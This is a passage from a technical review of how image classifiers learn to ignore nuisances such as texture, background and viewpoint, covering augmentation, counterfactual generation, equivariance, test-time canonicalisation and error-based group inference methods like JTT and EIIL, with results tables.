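The best-known augmentation aimed at a particular nuisance is stylised ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues introduced in their work on texture bias. They repainted ImageNet photographs in the styles of paintings, an intervention on texture that keeps the outlines of objects but makes texture nearly useless for predicting the class. Networks trained on the repainted images relied more on shape and were also more robust to noise, blur and other corruptions. Many researchers believed that the greater reliance on shape caused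 the improved robustness.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, tested this by raising shape bias in a different way. Using 20 ImageNet classes, they trained a ResNet-18 on edge maps (line drawings extracted from photographs) and on several mixtures of edges, paintings and photographs. Every network also trained on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on them. The next table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and by texture, and its average accuracy over 15 kinds of corruption.

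| Additional training images | By shape | By texture | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Adding edge maps to the training data raised shape bias more than adding stylised photographs did, but it slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted images. The most robust network had one of the weaker shape biases. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that variation in style produced the robustness and that shape bias was a by-product. Taking the styles from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as taking them from paintings.

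Edge maps look so unlike photographs that a network could learn to handle them separately, but at least some of the learning carried over, because the edge-map networks chose shape more often on the cue-conflict images, which aren't line drawings. Mummadi and colleagues also extended their findings to 200 classes and deeper networks.

In another experiment, they took a network trained on ordinary photographs and retrained only the scale and shift settings of its normalisation layers on blurred images. Accuracy on blurred images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. The filters hadn't changed, so the network must already have had features that survive blurring but given them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about a bird classifier after retraining only its last layer.

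### Shortcuts in self-supervised learning

The background colour in Causal3DIdent was an artificial case. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (*Views Can Be Deceiving*, 2024) looked for the same problem on the standard benchmarks, where nuisance and label are partly confounded. They asked how often the usual augmentations make an image from one group look like an image from another. If crops and colour changes obscure the difference between two kinds of bird more than the difference between lake and forest, the network will learn similar representations for different birds on the same background.

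They measured how strongly augmentation connects each pair of groups by training a classifier to tell the two groups apart after augmentation and using its error rate as the score.

| Dataset | Error when groups share the nuisance but not the class | Error when groups share the class but not the nuisance |
|---|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 16.3% | 13.6% |
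| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% |

The first number is higher on every dataset. Part of the gap may not come from augmentation, since bird species are harder to tell apart than lakes and forests in any image. Either way, the effect on training is similar, because it is easier for the network to group images by background than by species.

Hamidieh and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with four groups of equal size, that such connections can make a later linear classifier rely on the nuisance. Balancing the groups doesn't prevent this, because it changes how many images each group has, not what augmentation does to them. Balancing also gave no consistent benefit in their experiments. They used group labels to rebalance the self-supervised training data in three ways on five datasets, and the changes in worst-group accuracy ranged from −19.4 to +4.1 points.

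On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was only 48.3%, even though they had trained the final linear classifier on balanced data. They contrast this with supervised training, where a balanced last layer is often enough. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because their networks started from random weights, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues' were pretrained on ImageNet. A network trained on fewer than 5,000 images without labels may not have learned much about birds.

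Hamidieh and colleagues' remedy alters the network instead of the image. One view goes through the normal encoder, the other through a copy whose smallest weights in the later layers are set to zero, and training makes the two outputs more similar. They suspect that this acts like an augmentation for rare groups, because pruning tends to make networks forget unusual examples first. Worst-group accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.3% on Waterbirds and from 77.5% to 83.1% on CelebA. This training stage needed no labels, but balancing the data for the final classifier still required group labels.

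### Generated counterfactual images

An image generator can make changes that no simple formula can, such as turning a lake into a forest. It can therefore produce counterfactual images, which show what a photograph would have looked like with one factor changed. Generating more images isn't enough on its own, because, as *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) points out, random samples from a generator follow the same joint distribution as its training data and so repeat the confounding. If 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on water, about 95% of the generated ones will be too, so a person or an algorithm has to choose what to edit.

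The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method in which people look through the edits that a generator can make and pick those that don't affect the object's label, such as changes of background or camera angle.

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, automate more of the work. They keep the background and replace the object, using a text-to-image diffusion model:

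1. Show the model 20 to 40 images of each class and let it learn a new "word" for the appearance of that class.
2. Train an ordinary network with ERM and select the images in each class on which its loss is lowest. These mostly come from the large groups.
3. Find the object in each selected image with a segmentation model that takes a text prompt, such as "bird".
4. Have the diffusion model repaint that region as the other class. A landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in a forest.
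5. Discard failed edits, using the ERM network's predictions and a map of which pixels influenced them.
6. Retrain the network on the original and generated images together.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, from 42.2% to 85.8% on CelebA and from 67.0% to 81.2% on MetaShift. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data (DFR) gives 92.9%, 88.3% and 72.8%, so the method has a clear advantage only on MetaShift. The Waterbirds result was 93% with 30 example images in step 1, but about 90% with 10, 20 or 40.

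Knowledge of what to edit comes from several sources. The prompt in step 3 identifies the core feature, and for CelebA someone had to know that the relevant region is the hair. The segmentation and diffusion models add knowledge learned from other data. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also tuned their settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data and used group labels as one of two ways to find examples for step 1. Step 2 assumes that easy images follow the shortcut. This works on Waterbirds, but on CelebA, 5,125 of the 12,000 non-blond faces selected came from what they count as the minority group.

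The method can be used without specifying the nuisance. It keeps everything outside the object, so one edit can break the link between the label and several nuisances at once. That would be useful for data like UrbanCars, where methods that balanced one nuisance left the network relying on the other.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's own predictions during training to choose which parts of an image to edit. The method searches for a small set of regions whose removal pushes the prediction toward a competing class. It fills these regions with a mixture of blurred, low-frequency and average-colour versions of the same image, and checks that the network still predicts the correct class, but with less confidence. It then trains the network on the edited image with the original label, so the network has to use other evidence for that class.

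With a frozen CLIP encoder and a new linear classifier, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 77.1% on ImageNet and from 31.6% to 49.7% on ImageNet-R, which consists of drawings, cartoons and other renditions. For a ResNet-101, ImageNet accuracy stayed the same and ImageNet-R accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Most of CLIP's improvement seems to come from the filling, because choosing the regions by this search without the special filling raised ImageNet-R accuracy by only 3.1 points, compared with 18 points when the filling was included. The main comparison of strategies doesn't test the same filling on random regions, so it doesn't show how much the choice of region matters.

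The method doesn't require anyone to specify the nuisance, but it doesn't identify the nuisance either. Chen and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises a swan by its head alone, although the neck and wings, which are also core features, would be enough. If the network hides the swan's head and the lake is still visible, training rewards it as much for using the lake as for using the wings. They didn't test the method on Waterbirds or any other benchmark that measures worst-group accuracy, so it is unclear whether the method reduces reliance on nuisances or just spreads reliance over more cues.

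### Signal or ordinary data?

Mummadi and colleagues got most of the benefit of stylised training by taking styles from the dataset's own photographs. The extra images therefore needn't contain anything from outside the dataset, which strengthens the case for calling augmented images ordinary data.

But the choice of transformation can contain information that the dataset lacks. Colored MNIST and Lin and colleagues' MCOLOR have the same pooled training distribution, but the core feature is shape in Colored MNIST and colour in MCOLOR. Randomising the hue gives about 74% accuracy on Colored MNIST. On MCOLOR it would leave the network with only shape, which indicates the right label in 10% of the test images. The training images and labels can't explain this difference of over 60 points, because their pooled distribution is the same. Whoever chooses to randomise hue is assuming that colour is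 a nuisance factor, which is correct for Colored MNIST but wrong for MCOLOR. Von Kügelgen and colleagues say that designing augmentations to preserve meaning is arguably a form of weak supervision.

Cropping combined with colour distortion, a generic augmentation recipe, made the object class readable from the learned representation in Causal3DIdent and also does well on ImageNet. It works for both because their labels name the kind of object, which rarely depends on exact colour or position.

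However, this signal takes unusually little work to provide. Labelling the nuisance requires a judgement for every image, whereas one decision to randomise hue covers the whole dataset and any groups missing from it. The method works only if someone can make the change. Changing hue takes a line of code and replacing a background takes a segmentation model, but no simple operation on a photograph of the front of a car reveals its side. For viewpoint, the pairs usually have to come from a camera that moves around the object, or the designer has to build the symmetry into the network.

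## How do networks learn to ignore viewpoint?

Background misleads a classifier because it is correlated with the label. Viewpoint can cause errors without that correlation, because training images rarely cover every view. For example, people photograph teapots mostly upright and from the side. If every other class appears in the same few views, viewpoint doesn't help predict the label, but the network may still fail on a teapot seen from above because no training image showed one from that angle.

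Viewpoint is also harder to change in an existing photograph. Rotating the photograph (in-plane rotation) only moves its pixels, whereas rotating the object (rotation in depth) reveals surfaces that the photograph doesn't show. Two objects can look the same from one angle and different from another.

Trained networks have long been poor at recognizing objects from unusual views. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on synthetic images of objects in unusual orientations. Accuracy was 29.5% lower on average than for the same objects upright.

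### Unseen combinations of category and viewpoint

The first controlled experiments used small networks trained from scratch. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network that has seen one car only from the front and another only from the side can recognise the first car from the side. One of their datasets, Biased-Cars, has 15,000 rendered street scenes with five car models, each shown from five ranges of angle between front and side. Another, iLab, has photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, taken from six directions.

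They arranged each dataset as a grid, with a row for every category and a column for every viewpoint, and held out one cell in each row and column for testing. They then trained networks on some of the remaining cells. The total number of training images stayed fixed (3,400 for Biased-Cars and 70,000 for iLab), so training on more cells meant fewer images per cell.

As the number of training combinations grew, accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially, while accuracy on new images of familiar ones fell somewhat. The improvement didn't depend on adding views closer to the missing ones, because it also appeared when Madan and colleagues added the closest views first and more distant ones later.

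But more combinations also weaken the confounding. With 18 of iLab's 36 combinations, each viewpoint occurs with only three of the six categories, so someone who knew the viewpoint could guess the category correctly a third of the time. With 30 combinations, that falls to a fifth, close to the one in six expected by chance. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better coverage and how much from weaker confounding.

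Madan and colleagues also compared two ways of learning both category and viewpoint. One used a shared network with common layers and two outputs. The other used separate networks with no common layers, so the category network never received viewpoint labels. Both did about equally well on familiar combinations of category and viewpoint, but the separate networks did much better on unseen ones, even with an eighth as many neurons. Training with viewpoint labels made the shared network preserve viewpoint information, although methods such as group DRO and reweighting can use nuisance labels to help remove a nuisance.

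To explain the difference, Madan and colleagues scored each neuron in the last convolutional layer. For a neuron that responds mainly to category, the score is √(S × I). The selectivity S is (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the neuron's average response to its preferred category and b is its average response to the others. The invariance I is 1 minus the range of its responses to the preferred category across viewpoints. For example, a neuron with a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and a range of 0.1 has S = 0.6, I = 0.9 and a score of 0.73. Scores rose with the number of training combinations and were higher in separate networks. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

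### Can one object's views help with another's?

In *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021) trained each network to tell apart 50 individual objects, such as 50 aeroplanes, from 4,000 images of each. The network saw between 10 and 40 of the objects from every orientation and the rest from a narrow set of orientations. They then tested it on the orientations missing from training.

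Increasing the number of fully seen objects improved recognition of the others, but only in orientations that amount to in-plane rotations of familiar ones. This pattern appeared in convolutional networks and in a vision transformer. Cooper and colleagues built a model to predict which new orientations a network would handle. For an object turned by an angle φ around an axis e from a familiar orientation to a new one, one part of the model, 1 − φ/π, measures how small the turn is. Another, |c · e|, measures how nearly the turn is in-plane by comparing the axis with the camera's direction c. A familiar view turned upside down gets 0 on the small-turn measure but 1 on the in-plane measure. The last part compares silhouettes.

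Invariance to even simple image operations can fail to transfer across classes when some classes are rare. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used 49 kinds of handwritten Japanese character. They gave each image one random rotation, independent of its label, and reduced the classes to sizes ranging from 4,828 images to 5. In other versions, they varied the background's brightness or the thickness of the strokes instead.

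They measured invariance by how much the predicted class probabilities changed when they transformed a test image again:

E[D_KL(P(· | x) ‖ P(· | x′))],

where x′ is the transformed image and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical. For all three nuisances, networks were less invariant on smaller classes. Showing the rare classes more often helped a little, but repeating five rotated characters doesn't add a sixth angle. The pattern remained when every class had the same number of original characters and the large classes had only more transformed copies of them, so variety mattered more than the number of originals.

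This seems to conflict with the in-plane transfer that Cooper and colleagues found. The amount of training data may explain the difference. Cooper and colleagues' networks were trained on at least ten objects shown from every side, and on thousands of images even of the objects shown from only some sides. In Zhou and colleagues' data, class sizes fall with the square of their rank, so the second-largest class has about 1,200 images and the tenth about 50. Few classes were large enough for a network to learn from them that rotation is irrelevant in general.

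As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues trained an image generator on the whole dataset to imitate the nuisance, then used it to augment the small classes. Compared with resampling alone, this raised accuracy averaged over classes from 42.2% to 50.0% for background brightness and from 39.5% to 49.2% for stroke thickness. They didn't try it for rotation because they knew of no generator of that type that had learned to rotate images. The method gave no improvement on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs.

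### How stable are large pretrained models?

More recent work tests models pretrained on large image collections. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, measured how much the features of nine such models change when the camera moves slightly. A view's instability is the average cosine distance between its features and those of neighbouring views. They counted roughly the top 3% of views as unstable and used clustering to divide these into two kinds:

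- *Accidental views* hide an object's structure. A painting seen exactly edge-on is just a line.
- *Unfamiliar views* show enough of the object, but from an angle that is probably rare in the training data.

They then trained a linear classifier on each model's features and tested it on new objects. ABO contains renderings of household products, and CO3D contains real videos taken by people walking around an object. The table gives accuracy for four of the models.

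| Model | ABO, stable | ABO, unfamiliar | ABO, accidental | CO3D, stable | CO3D, unfamiliar | CO3D, accidental |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP | 89.6% | 74.0% | 63.2% | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.1% | 88.4% | 79.3% | 99.7% | 96.5% | 87.3% |
| DINOv2 | 95.3% | 76.4% | 72.2% | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| SigLIP | 96.0% | 81.8% | 73.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |

The views that two models flagged as accidental overlapped moderately, by 0.52 on average (shared views divided by all views either model flagged), but those flagged as unfamiliar hardly overlapped (0.12). This makes sense if accidental views depend on geometry and unfamiliar ones on each model's training. More varied training could help with unfamiliar views, but no training can restore information that an accidental view doesn't contain.

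Viewpoint alone doesn't explain the drops in the results table. The columns contain different mixtures of objects, because paintings have accidental views and many tables don't. Some unstable CO3D frames are also blurred or partly blocked. The results table is a poor basis for ranking models, because each model has its own set of unstable views.

Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, selected video frames of 15 kinds of object at seven camera angles, between 0° and 90° from the video's starting view. They stored the features of small image patches from some angles, with labels for what each patch showed. To segment an image from another angle, they labelled each of its patches according to the 30 most similar stored patches, without any further training.

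The easiest version stores 0°, 30°, 60° and 90° and tests interpolation to the angles in between. The hardest stores only 0° and tests extrapolation to all angles up to 90°. Scores are the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the 15 classes and the background.

| Model | Interpolation (four stored angles) | Extrapolation (one stored angle) | Share of score kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
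| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 96% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 95% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 93% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 88% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 85% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 77% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 69% |

A model that interpolates well may not extrapolate well. DINO beats DINOv2 when it has four stored angles but loses to it with one. Some of the loss in performance in the hardest version may come from distance alone, because its test views are on average 52.5° from the nearest stored angle, compared with 15° in the easiest version. Lilova and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training makes the DINO models more stable, but the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

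As with background, a network can encode viewpoint even if its output ignores it. According to *PoseBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses renderings and real photographs, information about an object's pose is widespread in the features of pretrained vision models, although almost none of their training objectives require it. The amount doesn't rise steadily with model size.

### Several views, video and built-in symmetry

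A network can get the missing information about viewpoint from several views of one object, from video, or from a symmetry in its architecture.

Several views of the same object are the most direct source for learning to ignore viewpoint, and training can pair them, as in von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem. They can show rotation in depth and supply missing combinations of category and viewpoint. But someone has to photograph or render each object from many sides, and Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that views of one object help only partly with another. The theorem also assumes that each image determines the object in it, which isn't true of accidental views. In one of Michalkiewicz and colleagues' examples, a language model that used CLIP as its visual component described a dresser as a book.

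Video supplies pairs without anyone having to match them, because neighbouring frames usually show the same object from slightly different angles. Biological vision may learn this way too. M-theory, a theory of the visual cortex from Tomaso Poggio and colleagues, proposes the following procedure:

1. Watch some objects move or turn, and store the resulting views as templates.
2. Compare a new image with every stored view by taking the dot product of the two.
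3. Keep only the distribution of these similarities, not which view produced which.

For an in-plane rotation g, an image I and a template t, ⟨gI, t⟩ = ⟨I, g⁻¹t⟩, so turning the image has the same effect on their similarity as turning the template the other way. If the stored views of the template include every rotation, turning the image only changes which view produces which similarity, and the distribution of similarities stays the same. The templates needn't resemble the new image, so the views an infant sees while turning a toy in its hands could help it learn to recognise quite different objects.

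This argument fails for rotation in depth, which cannot be undone using the image alone. The theory then guarantees only approximate invariance, and only if the templates resemble the new object, so recognising a turned face requires experience of other faces turning. Cooper and colleagues' networks learned from separate images rather than video, but they also transferred in-plane rotation more readily than rotation in depth.

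Video can't show sides of an object that the camera never films, and a cut between scenes can produce a false pair, in which the two frames show different objects. The background also tends to stay the same from one frame to the next, so a network that learns to preserve whatever neighbouring frames share could encode the lake behind a gull as well as the gull itself.

Building a symmetry into the architecture requires no extra images. A function f is *equivariant* to a transformation t if f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)), meaning that transforming the input changes the output in a predictable way. Convolution is equivariant to shifts because it applies the same filter across the whole image. Averaging the filter's responses over all positions then gives approximate invariance. Madan and colleagues tested networks on digits placed in nine positions. When they removed the final pooling step, which does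 this averaging, recognition of unseen combinations of digit and position fell to the baseline.

Other architectures extend the idea to in-plane rotation. Because the symmetry applies to every class, it could help with a character that has only five training images. But it also applies where it shouldn't, since a network that ignores all in-plane rotation can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. Nor does it make varied data unnecessary. Madan and colleagues tested two rotation-equivariant designs on rotated digits, and both still improved as they saw more combinations. (The score included naming the rotation, so this isn't a pure test of invariance.)

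This approach can't handle rotation in depth when the input is a single photograph, because it requires transformations that form a group, which means, among other things, that each one can be undone. Networks that take 3D points as input, however, can be symmetric under these rotations.

### Searching for a familiar view

A system can also leave the classifier sensitive to viewpoint and change the image instead. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, introduced FoCAL, which replaces each test image with a more typical view of the same object. It works like this:

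1. A generator called TRELLIS produces views of the object from all around it, at intervals of 30°, starting from the single test image.
2. Each view gets an energy, which is low if the image looks typical. One part of the energy is low when CLIP matches the image strongly to some category. The other is the error a diffusion model makes when it predicts the noise added to the image.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the view with the lowest energy.

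If all the possible transformations are invertible, this makes the output invariant, because every starting view leads to the same set of candidates and so to the same minimum. In-plane rotation is invertible. For changes of viewpoint, TRELLIS has to generate the object's hidden sides, and it may generate them differently from two photographs of the same object, so Singhal and colleagues claim only approximate invariance for viewpoint. They also note that an invariant method can give the same wrong answer for every view.

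On Objaverse-LVIS, a collection of 3D models, FoCAL raised accuracy on the worst views from 12.0% to 62.0%. On CO3D, it raised accuracy by 43.8 points on frames where the original classifier gave the correct label a probability below 0.3, and by 26.8 points where that probability was below 0.5. The researchers selected these images because the classifier did badly on them. Almost any change of view would help on such images, so FoCAL would improve accuracy less on ordinary photographs.

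FoCAL can be compared with learned invariance on in-plane rotation. On rotated images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with rotation augmentation reached 72% accuracy, one that used FoCAL instead reached 72.1%, and one that used both reached 73.2%. FoCAL also improved CLIP's accuracy by 9.9 points under colour shifts and 4.1 points under contrast shifts.

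The search takes a lot of computation, because every candidate view needs its own rendering and energy calculation, and a full sphere of views at 30° intervals has about 60 candidates. Singhal and colleagues suggest searching only when an image looks unusual. In a preliminary test, they could tell upright from rotated images with 95% accuracy by comparing the image's energy with that of two rotated copies.

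FoCAL doesn't need viewpoint labels or a retrained classifier, but it still depends on outside information. As with augmentation, someone has to choose which factor to vary, and Singhal and colleagues leave open how a system could choose it itself. FoCAL's information about what a hidden side probably looks like and which views are typical comes from the data used to train the generator, CLIP and the diffusion model.

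## Can the missing signal be inferred from a model's own errors?

A network that relies on the background will mostly fail on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Its mistakes may therefore identify the conflicting training images without background labels. Several methods train a first model, treat its errors or losses as a sign of conflict, and then reweight or divide the data for another model. These methods work only if the training data contains some conflicting examples, so the evidence below concerns partial confounding unless stated otherwise.

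### From mistakes to weights or environments

Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a biased network and a main network side by side:

1. Train the biased network with a loss that favours examples it already finds easy, so that it commits to the shortcut.
2. For each training example, compute the biased network's loss L_B and the main network's loss L_D.
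3. Train the main network with the example weighted by L_B/(L_B + L_D).

Suppose the main network has a loss of 0.5 on each of two waterbirds, one on land and one on water. If the biased network's loss is 3.0 on the bird on land and 0.05 on the bird on water, the first bird gets a weight of 0.86 and the second gets 0.09.

Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu et al., 2021) replaces these shifting weights with a single list of misclassified images. It trains an ordinary network briefly, collects the training images it misclassifies, and then trains a new network with each of those images counted λ times.

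EIIL, the method of Creager and colleagues, turns the mistakes into environments:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give every training example a probability of belonging to environment 1 rather than environment 2. Adjust these probabilities until the IRM penalty on the reference model is as large as possible.
3. Train a new model on the two environments, using IRM or group DRO.

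As an example of step 2, a reference model for Colored MNIST might follow colour and give a probability of 0.85 to the label that colour indicates. The penalty measures how quickly the loss in each environment changes when we scale the model's outputs up or down. As the scale increases, the loss falls at a rate of 0.26 for an image whose colour matches its label and rises at a rate of 1.47 for an image whose colour doesn't. Over the whole training set, these changes cancel. In the dataset's own environments, where colour is right 80% and 90% of the time, the loss rises at an average rate of only 0.09 in the first and falls at the same rate in the second. The penalty is largest when one environment contains all the matching images and the other contains the rest.

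Like JTT, EIIL sorts the images by whether the reference model is right. On one large dataset, Creager and colleagues skipped the search and split the data directly by the reference model's errors.

### What EIIL's proposition says

Creager and colleagues measure how informative a partition is by the gap between the average labels in its two environments, computed for each output of the reference model and then averaged. According to their Proposition 1, if the reference model uses only the nuisance, this gap is largest when one environment holds the examples whose nuisance agrees with the label and the other holds the rest. In Colored MNIST, all red digits then have label 1 in one environment and label 0 in the other, and green digits have the opposite labels. The gap is 1, the maximum for a binary label, compared with 0.1 for the dataset's own environments.

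Shape still matches the label 75% of the time in both inferred environments, so IRM can rely on shape and ignore colour. IRM reached 68.4% test accuracy with the inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones, a difference of about one standard deviation.

Other partitions can have the same maximum gap, and the proposition doesn't rule them out. Putting all the examples with label 1 in one environment and all those with label 0 in the other also gives a gap of 1, and then no feature looks stable. In the colour example, the IRM penalty disfavours that split because the upward and downward pulls cancel within each label.

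EIIL depends on its reference model relying on the nuisance. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the label noise in Colored MNIST, which changes how reliably shape predicts the label but leaves colour at 85%. With noise above 20%, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM learned shape, and EIIL failed because it treated shape as the nuisance. When they replaced the ERM reference model with a hand-coded colour classifier, EIIL did well at every noise level, so the partitioning step worked as long as someone specified the nuisance feature.

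A better partitioning step can't remove the need to assume that the first model relies on the nuisance. A corollary of Lin and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers any partition computed from images and labels. If two processes with opposite core features produce the same pooled data, the computation returns the same partition for both, so the resulting model is wrong for one of them. This happened to LfF and EIIL when Lin and colleagues reversed the role of colour. The assumption therefore has to come from knowledge of the task. It is often reasonable for photographs, but the data can't confirm it.

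### How clean is the set of errors?

Even when the first model does rely on the nuisance, it will make some mistakes for other reasons. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate how much this matters. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which the nuisance agrees with the label, and let ε be how often the model's answer departs from the nuisance. The share of conflicting examples among the errors is

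(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95, conflicting examples make up 100% of the first model's errors if ε is zero, 72% if ε is 0.02 and 32% if ε is 0.10. So when the model departs from the shortcut in a tenth of cases, most of its errors are ordinary images. Under full confounding (ρ = 1), the first model still makes mistakes, but none of them are conflicting examples, so upweighting them gives the next model no information about the nuisance.

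The errors also disappear once a network has memorised the exceptions. Delzer and Bender trained nine networks on small, heavily confounded datasets, and seven ended up classifying every training image correctly. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for a single pass through the data, and training it for longer made EIIL work less well. XRM, another method that Garg and colleagues describe, avoids the problem by training two networks on separate halves of the data and using each one's confident mistakes on the half it hasn't seen.

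Some rare groups aren't hard to classify. In a version of MNIST where the digit 8 is scarce, ERM reaches 93.9% in the worst group, JTT 92.2% and EIIL 94.0%, so using errors to find the group barely helps. Garg and colleagues also tested photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear beside many benign lesions and no malignant ones. JTT's AUROC there was 0.892, below ERM's 0.957. JTT probably gave extra weight to lesions that are difficult to diagnose, along with any images that went against the shortcut.

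### Newer stand-ins for the label

Garg and colleagues' own method, neural classification trees (NCT), uses correctness as its stand-in for the nuisance label, but keeps the resulting division in the finished network:

1. Train a network for one to three passes through the data.
2. Divide each class into an easy part, which the network got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong.
3. Train a separate output for each part, and allow the hard part a more flexible one.
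4. Repeat the division if a validation check favours a deeper tree. At test time, the output with the highest score determines the class.

On Waterbirds, the hard landbird output captured 82% of the landbirds on water, and the easy one kept 92% of the landbirds on land. Because landbirds on land are far more numerous in the training set, applying these rates to it would put about 151 landbirds on water in the hard part, together with as many as 269 landbirds on land. NCT's worst-group accuracy was still 88.0%, so the hard part evidently doesn't have to contain only landbirds on water to be useful.

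*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) identifies nuisances by their correlation with the label, not by the model's errors or losses. In its method, SITAR, an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it) learns to represent each image as a list of numbers that vary as independently as possible. SITAR computes v_j, the absolute correlation between the jth number and the label, and adds random noise to each number in proportion to v_j. The classifier has to predict the label from the noisy list and give nearly the same output as it does without the noise.

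Pal and colleagues prove that, for small noise, this amounts to penalising the classifier's sensitivity to the jth number in proportion to v_j², plus a term for the curvature of its output. They call this targeted Jacobian regularisation, after the matrix of those sensitivities. In Colored MNIST, colour has a correlation of 0.7 with the label and shape 0.5, so the penalty's weight would be about twice as large for colour as for shape (0.49 against 0.25).

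Pal and colleagues report that SITAR, which doesn't look for conflicting examples, remains robust when the training data contain none. But in that case correlation with the label can't separate the features. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, bird and background both have a correlation of 1 with the label. Even in the actual Waterbirds training set, a number that recorded the background exactly would have a correlation of 0.87, while one that recorded the type of bird would have a correlation of 1 and so receive more noise. The method therefore has to rely on the autoencoder capturing the nuisance clearly in a few numbers and the core feature only faintly. That is plausible for large backgrounds and strong colours, but it is still an assumption about which features are easy. Lin and colleagues' corollary applies to SITAR as much as to EIIL, since the correlations come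 from images and labels.

### Do group labels still give better results?

Garg and colleagues collected worst-group accuracies for methods that use group labels in training, only in validation, or not at all. In the table, CnC extends JTT with a contrastive loss that pushes the inferred groups apart. GEORGE clusters an ERM network's representations, and ExMap clusters heatmaps that show which parts of an image drove each prediction. "Coloured digits" is a version of Colored MNIST with five classes, in which colour matches the class in 99.5% of the training images.

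| Method | Group labels used in | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group DRO | training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | 78.5% |
| DFR | validation | 92.1% | 86.9% | – |
| CnC | validation | 88.5% | 88.8% | 77.4% |
| JTT | validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 74.5% |
| EIIL | validation | 87.3% | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| ExMap | nowhere | 92.5% | 84.4% | – |
| NCT | nowhere | 88.0% | 86.1% | 72.9% |
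| GEORGE | nowhere | 76.2% | 53.7% | 76.4% |
| ERM | nowhere | 63.3% | 40.3% | 0.0% |

Training with group labels gives the best results on CelebA and the coloured digits, but it beats the best method that trains without them by only 3 and 2 points, respectively. On Waterbirds it has no lead. One could conclude from this table that a model's own behaviour supplies nearly everything that nuisance labels do.

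But most of the figures come from separate papers with different tuning, and at least one is doubtful. Garg and colleagues attribute the EIIL results on Waterbirds and CelebA to Creager and colleagues, whose paper reports 78.7% on Waterbirds and has no CelebA experiments. In that paper, ERM reached 60.3% and group DRO 84.6%, so EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap. The middle tier also combines methods that use the validation labels differently, since DFR fits its last layer to them while JTT uses them only to choose its settings.

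### The labels hidden in model selection

Choosing settings can matter as much as fitting the network. JTT's users have to choose how long to train the first model and how large to make λ. Suppose the first model predicts the label that matches the background on all but 2% of the Waterbirds training images. Its errors then include about 235 conflicting images and 91 ordinary ones. Across the whole training set, conflicting and ordinary images have equal total weight when λ is about 31. With a much smaller λ, the background still predicts the label, and with a much larger one, it starts to predict the opposite label. Users can't calculate the right λ without knowing how many of the errors are conflicting examples, so they tune it by worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels.

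This kind of tuning also helps ordinary training (ERM). It raised the worst-group accuracy of Puli and colleagues' ERM networks on CelebA by 15 points, to 72.8%. JTT leads the ERM result in the table by 41 points, but leads this tuned ERM by only 8. The comparison is rough, because the experiments differ and the tuned result averages two runs. Still, a large part of JTT's apparent gain could come from the validation labels rather than the list of errors.

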